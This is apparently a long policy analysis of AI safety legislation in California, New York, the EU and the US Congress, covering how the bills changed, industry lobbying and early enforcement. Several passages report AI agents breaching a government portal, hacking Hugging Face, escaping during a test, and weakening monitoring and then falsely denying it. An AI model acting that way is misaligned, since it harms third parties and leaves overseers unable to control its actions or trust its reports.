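SB 53 dropped the rule against releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk and the requirement that a developer be able to shut a model down. The law firm Steptoe notes that earlier proposals had also included third-party audits. A developer must now describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but the statute does not require it to hire any. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to these fines, with revenue just over $500 million.

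SB 53 is stricter in one respect than the bill Newsom vetoed, because the attorney general can seek a fine for a missing document even if nobody has been hurt. A company can also be fined for breaking its own safety framework, whereas before 2026 it risked only embarrassment.

The company still writes the framework and may loosen it at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. So the law would not prevent a rewrite like Anthropic's of February 2026. And because the fines are for breaking promises, a company has some reason to make fewer or vaguer promises.

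### How the RAISE Act changed after it passed

State senator Andrew Gounardes and state assembly member Alex Bores wanted New York's law to be stricter than California's. When the Senate passed the bill on 12 June 2025, Gounardes (2025) compared using powerful AI without safeguards to letting a child ride in a car with no seatbelt.

The version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. It barred them, much as SB 1047 would have, from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same amounts SB 1047 would have allowed for a $100 million model.

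New York's governor can wait until the end of the year to decide on a bill and ask for changes in return for signing it. The legislature then passes the changes as a separate bill. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless its entire text was replaced with California's law. She and Bores settled on a compromise that used much of California's text and kept several provisions from the original bill. Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025.

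The Senate passed the amendments by 58 votes to 1 in January 2026, according to AI Law Wiki, and Hochul signed them on 27 March. The amended act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares the bills.

| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53 | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with a frontier model that have spent over $100 million on computing power to train such models | Same as SB 53, except for universities' research |
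| Duties before release | Publish a protocol, test the model, add safeguards; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model | Publish a protocol, keep records of tests, add safeguards; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Same as SB 53, and file a disclosure statement with the state |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
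| Largest penalty for developers | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Liability under the bill | Attorney general could sue for fines, damages and court orders | Attorney general can sue for fines | Attorney general could sue for fines and court orders; no private lawsuits | Attorney general can sue for fines; no private lawsuits |

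All four versions leave other laws in place, so an injured person can still sue a developer for negligence.

The amended act resembles California's but is stricter in several ways. Companies have three days to report an incident, compared with 15 in California, and must describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, where California requires only a description. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme, and the large developers will pay for it. They may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that names their main owners. MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) correctly describes the amendment as adding reporting and registration requirements, but leaves out everything the amendment removed.

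### What counts as an incident

The San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newsroom, investigated how companies shaped SB 53 and the RAISE Act and found that the most important change was to the definition of an incident. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have required a company to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft clearly increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, a theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury.

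If a criminal group stole the weights of a model that can help design biological weapons, the original RAISE Act would probably have required the company to tell the state within three days, while the police might still have time to act. Under the current laws, the company doesn't have to report the theft itself until somebody has been hurt. California's lawmakers made this change in the weeks before they passed SB 53, and New York's lawmakers made it by copying 12 lines of California's text.

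The newspaper goes a little too far in concluding that the change turned an early warning system into "an exercise in post-disaster documentation". Both laws also require a report, even if nobody has been hurt, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. Developers must also send the states regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

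The incidents of 2026 show how much the definition matters. In June an OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare portal, but this probably did not count under SB 53 because the direct effects were minor. The original RAISE Act covered a model acting on its own initiative if this was evidence of a higher risk of critical harm, so OpenAI might have had to report the breach to New York in June. Australia would not necessarily have heard about it any sooner. The agent that weakened OpenAI's monitoring and then falsely denied it is a closer case under SB 53. OpenAI would have to decide whether that behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and a company can usually find a reason to think it did not.

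A broad definition also has drawbacks. The original RAISE Act listed any "unauthorized use" of a frontier model as a possible incident, and people misuse popular models constantly. Companies might have sent in hundreds of trivial reports to be safe, and officials could have missed a serious one among them. That is a reason to narrow the list, but not to leave out the theft of a dangerous model.

### How the companies lobbied

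The San Francisco Public Press reports that technology lobbyists told Wiener they disapproved of early versions of SB 53. Late amendments cut the fines, narrowed whistleblower protections, relaxed the reporting rules and removed the audits. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, and it spent $200,000 lobbying on it.

In New York, opponents also appealed to the public. The American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $100,000 on online advertisements and sent New Yorkers text messages warning that the act would destroy jobs. A super PAC funded by AI investors and executives set out to defeat Bores, who was by then running for Congress.

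Hochul raised money in San Francisco for her re-election, with help from Ron Conway, an investor who backed that super PAC, and from the head of a New York technology group that had lobbied against the act. The act's supporters gave to her too. In October 2025 Bores co-hosted a fundraiser with AI experts and software engineers that brought her campaign nearly $250,000. The donations show that both sides wanted the governor's attention, but not which side influenced her more.

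The evidence that companies caused particular changes is also incomplete. Wiener did not respond to the newspaper's request for records of his contacts with the industry, and the legislature declined to release them. The changes match what the industry wanted and came during a heavy lobbying campaign, so the industry probably influenced them. But nobody outside the negotiations can say which company asked for the clause on stolen weights, or whether the governor's staff would have insisted on it anyway. More is known about New York, where Gounardes confirmed that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach.

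### SB 53 in its first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the first public accusation of a violation came within six weeks. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said this rating should have triggered protections against a model that deceives people or hides its abilities (Fortune, 2026).

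OpenAI replied that the group had misread its framework. The company said the framework required the extra safeguards only when a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work by itself for long periods, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

The dispute exposes a weakness in SB 53, which enforces whatever a company has written. SB 1047 would have required a protocol precise enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed it. SB 53 has no such rule, so a company can defend itself by pointing out that its promise was unclear. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

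In September the group accused OpenAI again, this time of releasing its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This accusation should be easier to settle, because anyone can check whether OpenAI published the assessments.

OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the incident. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A coalition of state attorneys general also demanded information from OpenAI after a security breach and said the company might have broken consumer protection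 and privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit calls OpenAI a public nuisance and accuses it of making deceptive claims about safety, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). A public nuisance is an activity that unreasonably interferes with a community's health, safety or comfort, and states have long sued polluters on that ground.

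Outsiders cannot easily judge how well SB 53's reporting rules are working. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. Fines also take time, because the attorney general has to win them in court.

### Florida asks a court to stop OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, went further than California without relying on a law about frontier models. In June 2026 he sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. He alleged that OpenAI had misrepresented the safety of ChatGPT, failed to warn people of its dangers and created a public nuisance. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that Florida won an early dispute over where to hear the case when a federal judge returned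 it to state court.

On 28 September Uthmeier asked a Highlands County court for a temporary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. It would bar OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that the request cited the Hugging Face hack, the breach in Australia and attempts to hack US government websites. It also cited news that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, most of which were not known to have caused any real harm.

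Uthmeier cited Altman's public support for slowing down and said that Altman could join the request if he had meant it. OpenAI replied that it wanted to work with Florida and other states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

OpenAI has a point. An injunction would bind OpenAI but not its competitors. A county judge would also have to decide which guardrails are adequate for a frontier model, and a statute about misleading customers offers little guidance on that. The owners of a hacked website may also never have been OpenAI's customers.

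But the case also shows what companies risk when they defeat a specific law. SB 1047 would have given them a list of duties, a standard of reasonable care and a cap on fines. Without a law like that, a state can still sue under broad older laws and ask the court to halt development, and the company knows much less about what would satisfy the court.

### Hollowed out, or the best that could pass?

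The San Francisco Public Press treats the two laws as a victory for the industry. Between June 2025 and March 2026, New York's act lost its ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, 90% of its fines and much of its early warning system. The newspaper reports that 84% of New Yorkers supported the original bill in polls, and that 73 of the 79 letters sent to legislators backed it. Because the bill lost its strongest parts in private talks during a lobbying campaign, it is natural to suspect that lobbyists weakened it.

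The other reading is that a weaker law in force is better than a strict bill that gets vetoed. SB 1047 passed the legislature and had support in most polls, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53 requires much less, and companies now face fines if they ignore it. Gounardes defended his own compromise in similar terms. He said he was happy with the result but did not regard it as the end of the conversation, and he hopes to restore some of what he lost.

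For California, the second reading is more convincing. Newsom had already vetoed Wiener's stricter bill, and a law that requires companies to publish their frameworks and follow them is a real improvement on voluntary commitments. It allowed the Midas Project to accuse OpenAI of breaking the law. The late change on stolen weights is harder to defend, since nothing in Newsom's veto message required it.

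New York's case is less clear, because after Hochul signed the original act, the legislature could have refused to pass her amendments and let the stricter version take effect. But legislators make this kind of deal with the governor every year, and breaking their word on this one would have given her good reason to veto their next bill instead of bargaining over it. They had given up their leverage before she signed, when she could still veto the bill, as she had reportedly threatened to do. Nobody knows whether she would have vetoed such a popular bill.

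Some of the changes also matter more than others. The $500 million revenue threshold exempts small companies but still covers the largest developers, so it does little to reduce safety. The smaller fines matter somewhat more, although even a $30 million fine would not deter a company worth hundreds of billions. Losing the ban on dangerous releases matters a great deal, but courts would have found that rule the hardest to apply. The requirement to report a stolen model would have put almost no burden on an honest company, and its removal from both laws is the best evidence for the view that lobbying took out much of their substance.

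## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets duties that companies cannot rewrite, whereas California and New York mostly hold companies to promises they wrote themselves. EU officials can fine a model maker up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or order its model off the market. The Act became law in August 2024, despite opposition from American and European firms and, for a few weeks, from three of the EU's largest governments. Lobbyists then turned to how officials should interpret the Act and when it should apply.

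### What the Act requires

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021 as a law about uses of AI, with stricter rules for riskier uses. The Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, lists nine banned practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. "High-risk" uses, such as ranking job applicants, marking exams or deciding who gets a loan, are legal, but the software's seller has to manage the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Companies that offer chatbots or publish deepfakes mainly have to tell people that AI is involved. The Act adds no new duties for most other AI, such as spam filters.

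A general-purpose model doesn't fit this scheme, because the same model can write a poem or rank job applicants. The final law therefore gives the makers of such models separate duties, which apply however customers use the models. Each maker must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its maker must also test it, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

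The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days. A maker can argue that its model is less capable than the amount of computation suggests, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it considers the model just as capable as those above it.

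The Commission's AI Office enforces the duties on general-purpose models, while national authorities handle most other systems. The largest fine for a model maker is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. By comparison, California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

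### "Mandatory self-regulation"

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no duties for general-purpose models. When governments and members of the European Parliament began to add some in 2022, Google and Microsoft argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that put a model to a risky use, not on those that build it. OpenAI similarly argued, in a paper for EU officials that September, that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself. *Time* magazine later obtained the paper.

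Sam Altman was already calling for AI regulation around the world when *Time* published the paper in June 2023. In May he had said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. One can consistently want regulation and dislike a particular draft. But OpenAI had privately asked for narrower duties on its own products, which fits what experts told Wei and colleagues, that companies are less supportive of regulation in private than in public.

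OpenAI got part of what it wanted. Parliament's June 2023 version did not treat all general-purpose models as high-risk, but it imposed separate duties on their makers.

The most serious threat to those duties came from European governments. In November 2023, with negotiations almost over, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation" instead. Model makers would have to follow codes of conduct and publish model cards, but there would be no penalties at first. Governments could add them later if companies repeatedly broke the codes. The three governments argued, much as the American companies had, that the risks lie in how people use AI, not in the technology itself.

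France and Germany each had a national firm to protect. Mistral AI, a seven-month-old Paris company, seemed to be Europe's best hope of a rival to OpenAI. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, advised Mistral, held shares in it and argued publicly against the draft. Aleph Alpha, from Heidelberg, had just announced more than $500 million in funding from a group that included Bosch and SAP. Both firms feared paying for compliance while still trying to catch up.

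That fear was reasonable, but dropping the duties would have moved the burden to even smaller firms. Suppose a German start-up builds recruitment software on an American model. If the law covered only uses of AI, the start-up would have to answer for biases in a model it did not train and cannot inspect. The model's maker could find and fix those biases once for all its customers, but would have no legal duty to do so.

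Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023 that kept binding duties and fines. The three governments won concessions on scope. The strictest duties would apply only to models above the computing threshold. By outside estimates, GPT-4 exceeded it, and no European model did. Makers of open models got lighter duties unless their models posed systemic risk. The deal also kept codes, but as a way for companies to show that they were complying with the law, not as a replacement for it.

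The case for protecting Mistral and Aleph Alpha soon weakened. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed members of Parliament who had heard Mistral described as Europe's independent alternative to American companies. Later that year Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build the largest models. The Act can hardly have been the main cause, since its duties on model makers did not apply until August 2025.

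### Writing the Code of Practice

The Act describes model makers' duties in only a few lines. It requires "adequate" cybersecurity, for example, without defining the term. The Commission asked independent experts to turn these lines into a detailed Code of Practice, with Yoshua Bengio among those leading the work on safety. Under this form of co-regulation, a company may sign the code or show that it complies with the Act in another way.

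Nearly a thousand organisations and individuals could comment on the drafts, but model makers also had their own workshops with the experts. The code went through three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and some requirements got weaker. The first draft treated large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk that every signer had to assess. The third draft made that assessment optional and cut many of the indicators that the second had proposed for measuring compliance.

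The final version of July 2025 restored a little of this. Signers must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks, but only four risks always need a full assessment: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signers must also have outside evaluators test a systemic-risk model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they search early and cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could become a large loophole if a company searches half-heartedly.

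The safety chapter is still much stricter than the American state laws. A signer must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, within five days of learning of it, even if nobody has been hurt. Lawmakers in California and New York dropped a similar requirement. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft accepted the European rule, which is strong evidence that companies can operate under it.

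Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic and Mistral also signed the code. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow Europe's development and use of AI. The US government had objected to the code in April 2025, before it was finished.

Meta refused to sign any of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and said that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules overreached.

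xAI's choice is the more informative of the two. If a company objects to the copyright rules but accepts the safety rules, the safety rules probably aren't what makes the code expensive. Refusing to sign does not exempt Meta from the Act, but it does mean that Meta has to persuade the AI Office some other way that it complies.

### The digital omnibus

A week before the code came out, more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to suspend the Act's main duties for two years. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that there would be no pause. But in November the Commission proposed a set of amendments, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), that included a pause.

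American pressure had grown in the meantime. According to Reuters' *EU weighs pausing parts of landmark AI act* (2025), which cites the *Financial Times*, Meta and Alphabet had urged changes for months, and the Trump administration had warned against measures that could cause trade tensions. A senior EU official said Brussels had been "engaging" with Washington on adjustments to the Act. The Irish Times' *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025) reports that European officials also feared Trump might respond to EU policies by cutting off weapons or intelligence for Ukraine.

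The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to apply once technical standards were ready, or at a final deadline if they were not ready by then. In March 2026, Parliament voted 569 to 45 to replace this with fixed dates, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. It approved the final text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied.

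| Rule | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-made content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
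| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The delay will still have an effect after the rules begin, because a high-risk system already on sale by then is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. (Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline.) A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it to private employers for years without meeting the new requirements. Under the original dates, it would have had to launch the tool before August 2026 to get the same exemption.

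The omnibus also removed most industrial machinery from the Act's direct scope, though the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to support staff in learning about it. The Commission had proposed removing that duty from companies altogether.

Parliament and the member states also made the law stricter in places. They added the ban on sexual images after a scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot. They gave the AI Office sole charge of most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so a company like Google faces one regulator for them instead of 27. That saves the company trouble, but a lenient national authority will also find it harder to protect the company.

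### For and against the delay

The best argument for the delay is that companies could not tell how to comply. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, and European standards bodies were supposed to specify how to test this. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it meets the law. Without one, it has to pay lawyers and engineers to guess, which a bank can afford much more easily than a start-up. According to the new regulation, delays in producing standards and setting up national authorities made compliance more expensive than expected.

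*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would act as their contact point. A company that wanted to comply with the law might have had no authority to ask for guidance.

Supporters of the delay also pointed to Europe's weak position in AI. Semafor's *EU mulls AI Act pullback to catch up in AI race* (2025) describes complaints from industries including banking and energy that the rules were complex and could stifle innovation. The governments approving the delay tied it to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. The competitiveness argument is weaker than the one about standards. European data law did reduce investment for a while, but European AI firms also lack capital and computing power,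 and delaying rules on hiring software does not provide either.

Opponents of the delay mostly objected that people would lose protections in the meantime. Simon, writing for the civil liberties group Liberties, argued that the Commission's proposal would delay essential safeguards and give large technology companies what they had lobbied for. Someone rejected by a biased hiring tool in 2027 can still sue under discrimination law, but may struggle to prove their case without the records the Act would have required. The delay also penalised companies that had spent money preparing for the August 2026 deadline.

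The Commission's proposal could also have given companies an incentive to delay the technical standards. Their employees help to write the standards, and the later they finished, the later the law would have applied to their employers, up to the final deadline. Parliament's fixed dates removed that incentive, but if the standards are late again, companies will have a precedent for requesting another delay.

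Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, compared eight proposed changes to EU digital laws with what companies had asked for (*Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back*, 2026). Seven closely matched the positions of large technology companies, according to The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026). The industry's spending on EU lobbying had risen from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million (Inside Telecom's *EU Tech Rules Face US Pressure*).

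A match does not show who persuaded whom, because European manufacturers, banks and several governments wanted some of the same changes. The eight changes also include amendments to privacy laws, and the comparison covers the Commission's proposal, not the AI law that passed. The duties for general-purpose models, which matter most to OpenAI, Google and Meta, stayed on schedule even though the executives' letter had asked for a pause on them, which is evidence against the simplest version of the story. The delay mainly helped companies that sell or use AI for particular purposes, many of them European.

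### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand documents from model makers, test their models, order them to fix problems and fine them. News of the Hugging Face hack had broken less than two weeks earlier. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for the makers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission was asking some of the most advanced developers how they prevented people or AI from stealing their models. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored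 the use of their models. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

Virkkunen did not name the companies at first. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. The AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). A company that ignores a request in Europe can expect a second one, and a fine if it ignores that too, whereas under the White House accord a company can hand over too little and stop there.

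The Commission has talked about going much further. On 11 September Regnier said the Act was "fully enforced" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The first claim was too strong, because the high-risk rules do not apply until the end of 2027. The Commission does have the legal power to restrict, withdraw or recall models, but by early December it had not announced a recall or a fine for any model maker.

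It may also have trouble punishing anyone for the incidents that prompted the requests, because legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers them. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agent escaped during a test. But it requires makers of systemic-risk models to reduce risks that arise from development. The answer may depend on whether the models involved were already on the market in Europe, and the Commission declined to say which versions were available there, Cornelißen reports. If the exemption applies, the Act has the same gap as any law based on Yann LeCun's distinction between research and products.

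Staffing is another limit. The AI Office has 145 employees, but only 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, Soares reports. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems sensible, since a small team could closely examine five companies but not dozens.

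The Commission also has to consider how the US government will react. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under the EU's competition law for digital markets, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". A large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would probably provoke a similar threat. So far the Commission has used the powers least likely to provoke one.

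### What companies have changed

Companies' response to the Act is easiest to see in the labelling of AI-made content. More than 180 organisations had signed a separate code on marking such content by the time the transparency rules took effect, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). OpenAI, one of the signers, has extended its hidden marks from images to audio, 高 reports. The company used such marks before the rules applied, so the Act may only have sped up something it was already doing.

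Companies have been slower to disclose their training data. The Act has required summaries of this data since August 2025, with an extra two years for older models. According to Euractiv, many developers had published only sketchy summaries or none when the Commission sent its first requests. Nobody could fine them for this during the first year, so their response to the Commission's questions will be a better test of the Act.

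The Act's effect on safety is difficult to separate from that of other pressures. Euractiv reports that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the Act, which is a clear case of a company acting because of the law, regardless of Benifei's complaint. xAI may be another case. It signed the code's safety chapter on 31 July 2025 and published its overdue safety framework in August, the month the duties on model makers began. The timing suggests that the Act helped, although xAI had also promised a framework in Seoul. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had safety frameworks by then.

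Some companies have responded to European rules by keeping products out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld its new image-processing models from the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main dispute at the time was over data protection, so the AI Act was at most partly responsible. Either way, European developers lacked access to models that their American competitors could download for free.

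## The United States Congress and the attempt to override state laws

The EU's AI Act gives companies one law for 27 countries. Many American AI companies want Congress to do something similar for the 50 states, by passing a single federal rule and overriding the states' own laws. Two attempts to override state laws failed in Congress in 2025, and Congress hasn't passed the federal rule either.

### One federal rule or fifty state ones

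Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Some federal laws set only a floor. States may not let employers pay less than the federal minimum wage, for example, but they may require more. Others set a ceiling, such as the law that stops states from requiring their own versions of the national nutrition label. Companies that ask for preemption of state AI laws usually want a ceiling. OpenAI and Google both asked the White House to support preemption in March 2025.

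A good reason for a federal ceiling is that state laws can conflict. Suppose one state requires the maker of a hiring tool to adjust its scores until it recommends men and women at similar rates, and another state forbids any adjustment by sex. The company can't sell the same tool in both. Even without a conflict, the costs add up. If complying with each state's law takes $100,000 a year in legal work, 50 laws cost $5 million. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, and half for one that takes in $10 million.

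This argument is much stronger for laws on everyday uses of AI than for the state safety laws on frontier models. California and New York exempt smaller companies from most duties, and New York copied much of California's text. A company that meets New York's deadlines for reporting incidents will generally meet California's too.

The less flattering reason to want preemption is that the federal rule may be weaker than the state laws it replaces. In 2003 California passed a law against sending marketing emails to people who hadn't agreed to receive them. Before it took effect, Congress overrode most of it with a national law that let companies send such emails until the recipient told them to stop.

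The federal rule may also never come. If Congress overrides the states first and promises a rule later, companies lose much of their reason to help pass one. A senator who opposed preemption made this point in a June 2025 speech (Congressional Record, 2025). The senator said Congress could avoid the problem by passing a national law, but there was "no appetite on the Republican side" for even discussing one.

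### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws, with no federal rule to replace them. Republican leaders put it in President Trump's tax and spending bill because a budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, as long as its provisions are about money. Most other bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate.

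Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the proposed moratorium on state AI rules as a condition on federal funds. States that took money from a $42.5 billion broadband programme would have had to stop enforcing their AI rules, according to Privacy Daily's *Paul Joins Growing Republican Senate Opposition to AI Moratorium Proposal* (2025).

Much of the opposition came from Cruz's own party. Three Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, asked their leader to drop the moratorium (PYMNTS, 2025). In the House, which had passed the whole bill by a single vote, Marjorie Taylor Greene threatened to vote against the bill if the moratorium stayed in (The Seattle Medium, *Senate removes AI regulation moratorium*, 2025). The campaign group Public Citizen counts 40 state attorneys general and 260 state lawmakers among the opponents (*Senate Votes 99-1 To Remove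 AI Moratorium From Budget*).

Cruz tried to win Blackburn over with a five-year version that exempted some state laws, including those protecting children and people's names, images and likenesses. She accepted, then changed her mind. StateScoop quoted her as saying the new text could still let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

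The vote count exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium. Cruz himself voted to remove it once the deal had collapsed, as did other senators who had been willing to support it a few days earlier. But the vote did show that few senators would fight to preempt state laws without a federal rule to replace them.

Supporters tried again that autumn. House Republican leaders considered attaching preemption to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year and members dislike voting against. Trump urged them to do it. Democrats and several Republicans, including the governors of Florida and Arkansas, objected, and the leaders gave up in early December.

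### The executive order and the Colorado lawsuit

Trump then acted without Congress. His order of 11 December 2025 calls for "a minimally burdensome national policy framework", according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order* (2025). A president can't override a state law by order, so this one puts pressure on the states instead. It tells the Justice Department to sue states and the Commerce Department to list state laws it considers onerous. It also restricts some federal money, including broadband programme funds, for states that keep such laws, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The Senate had rejected Cruz's attempt to use the same programme five months earlier.

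On 9 January 2026, the attorney general set up a task force to bring the lawsuits. Her memo, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), repeats Trump's complaint about "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and says the patchwork is hardest on start-ups.

The first case concerned a Colorado law, due to take effect on 30 June 2026, that required companies to take reasonable care that their AI systems did not discriminate unlawfully in decisions such as hiring. xAI sued on 9 April to stop it. The Justice Department joined the suit later that month, arguing that the law itself pushed companies to discriminate by race and sex and so violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection (Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*). This intervention appears to be the federal government's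 first attempt to strike down a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. Colorado's was also the only state law that the order had singled out (Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

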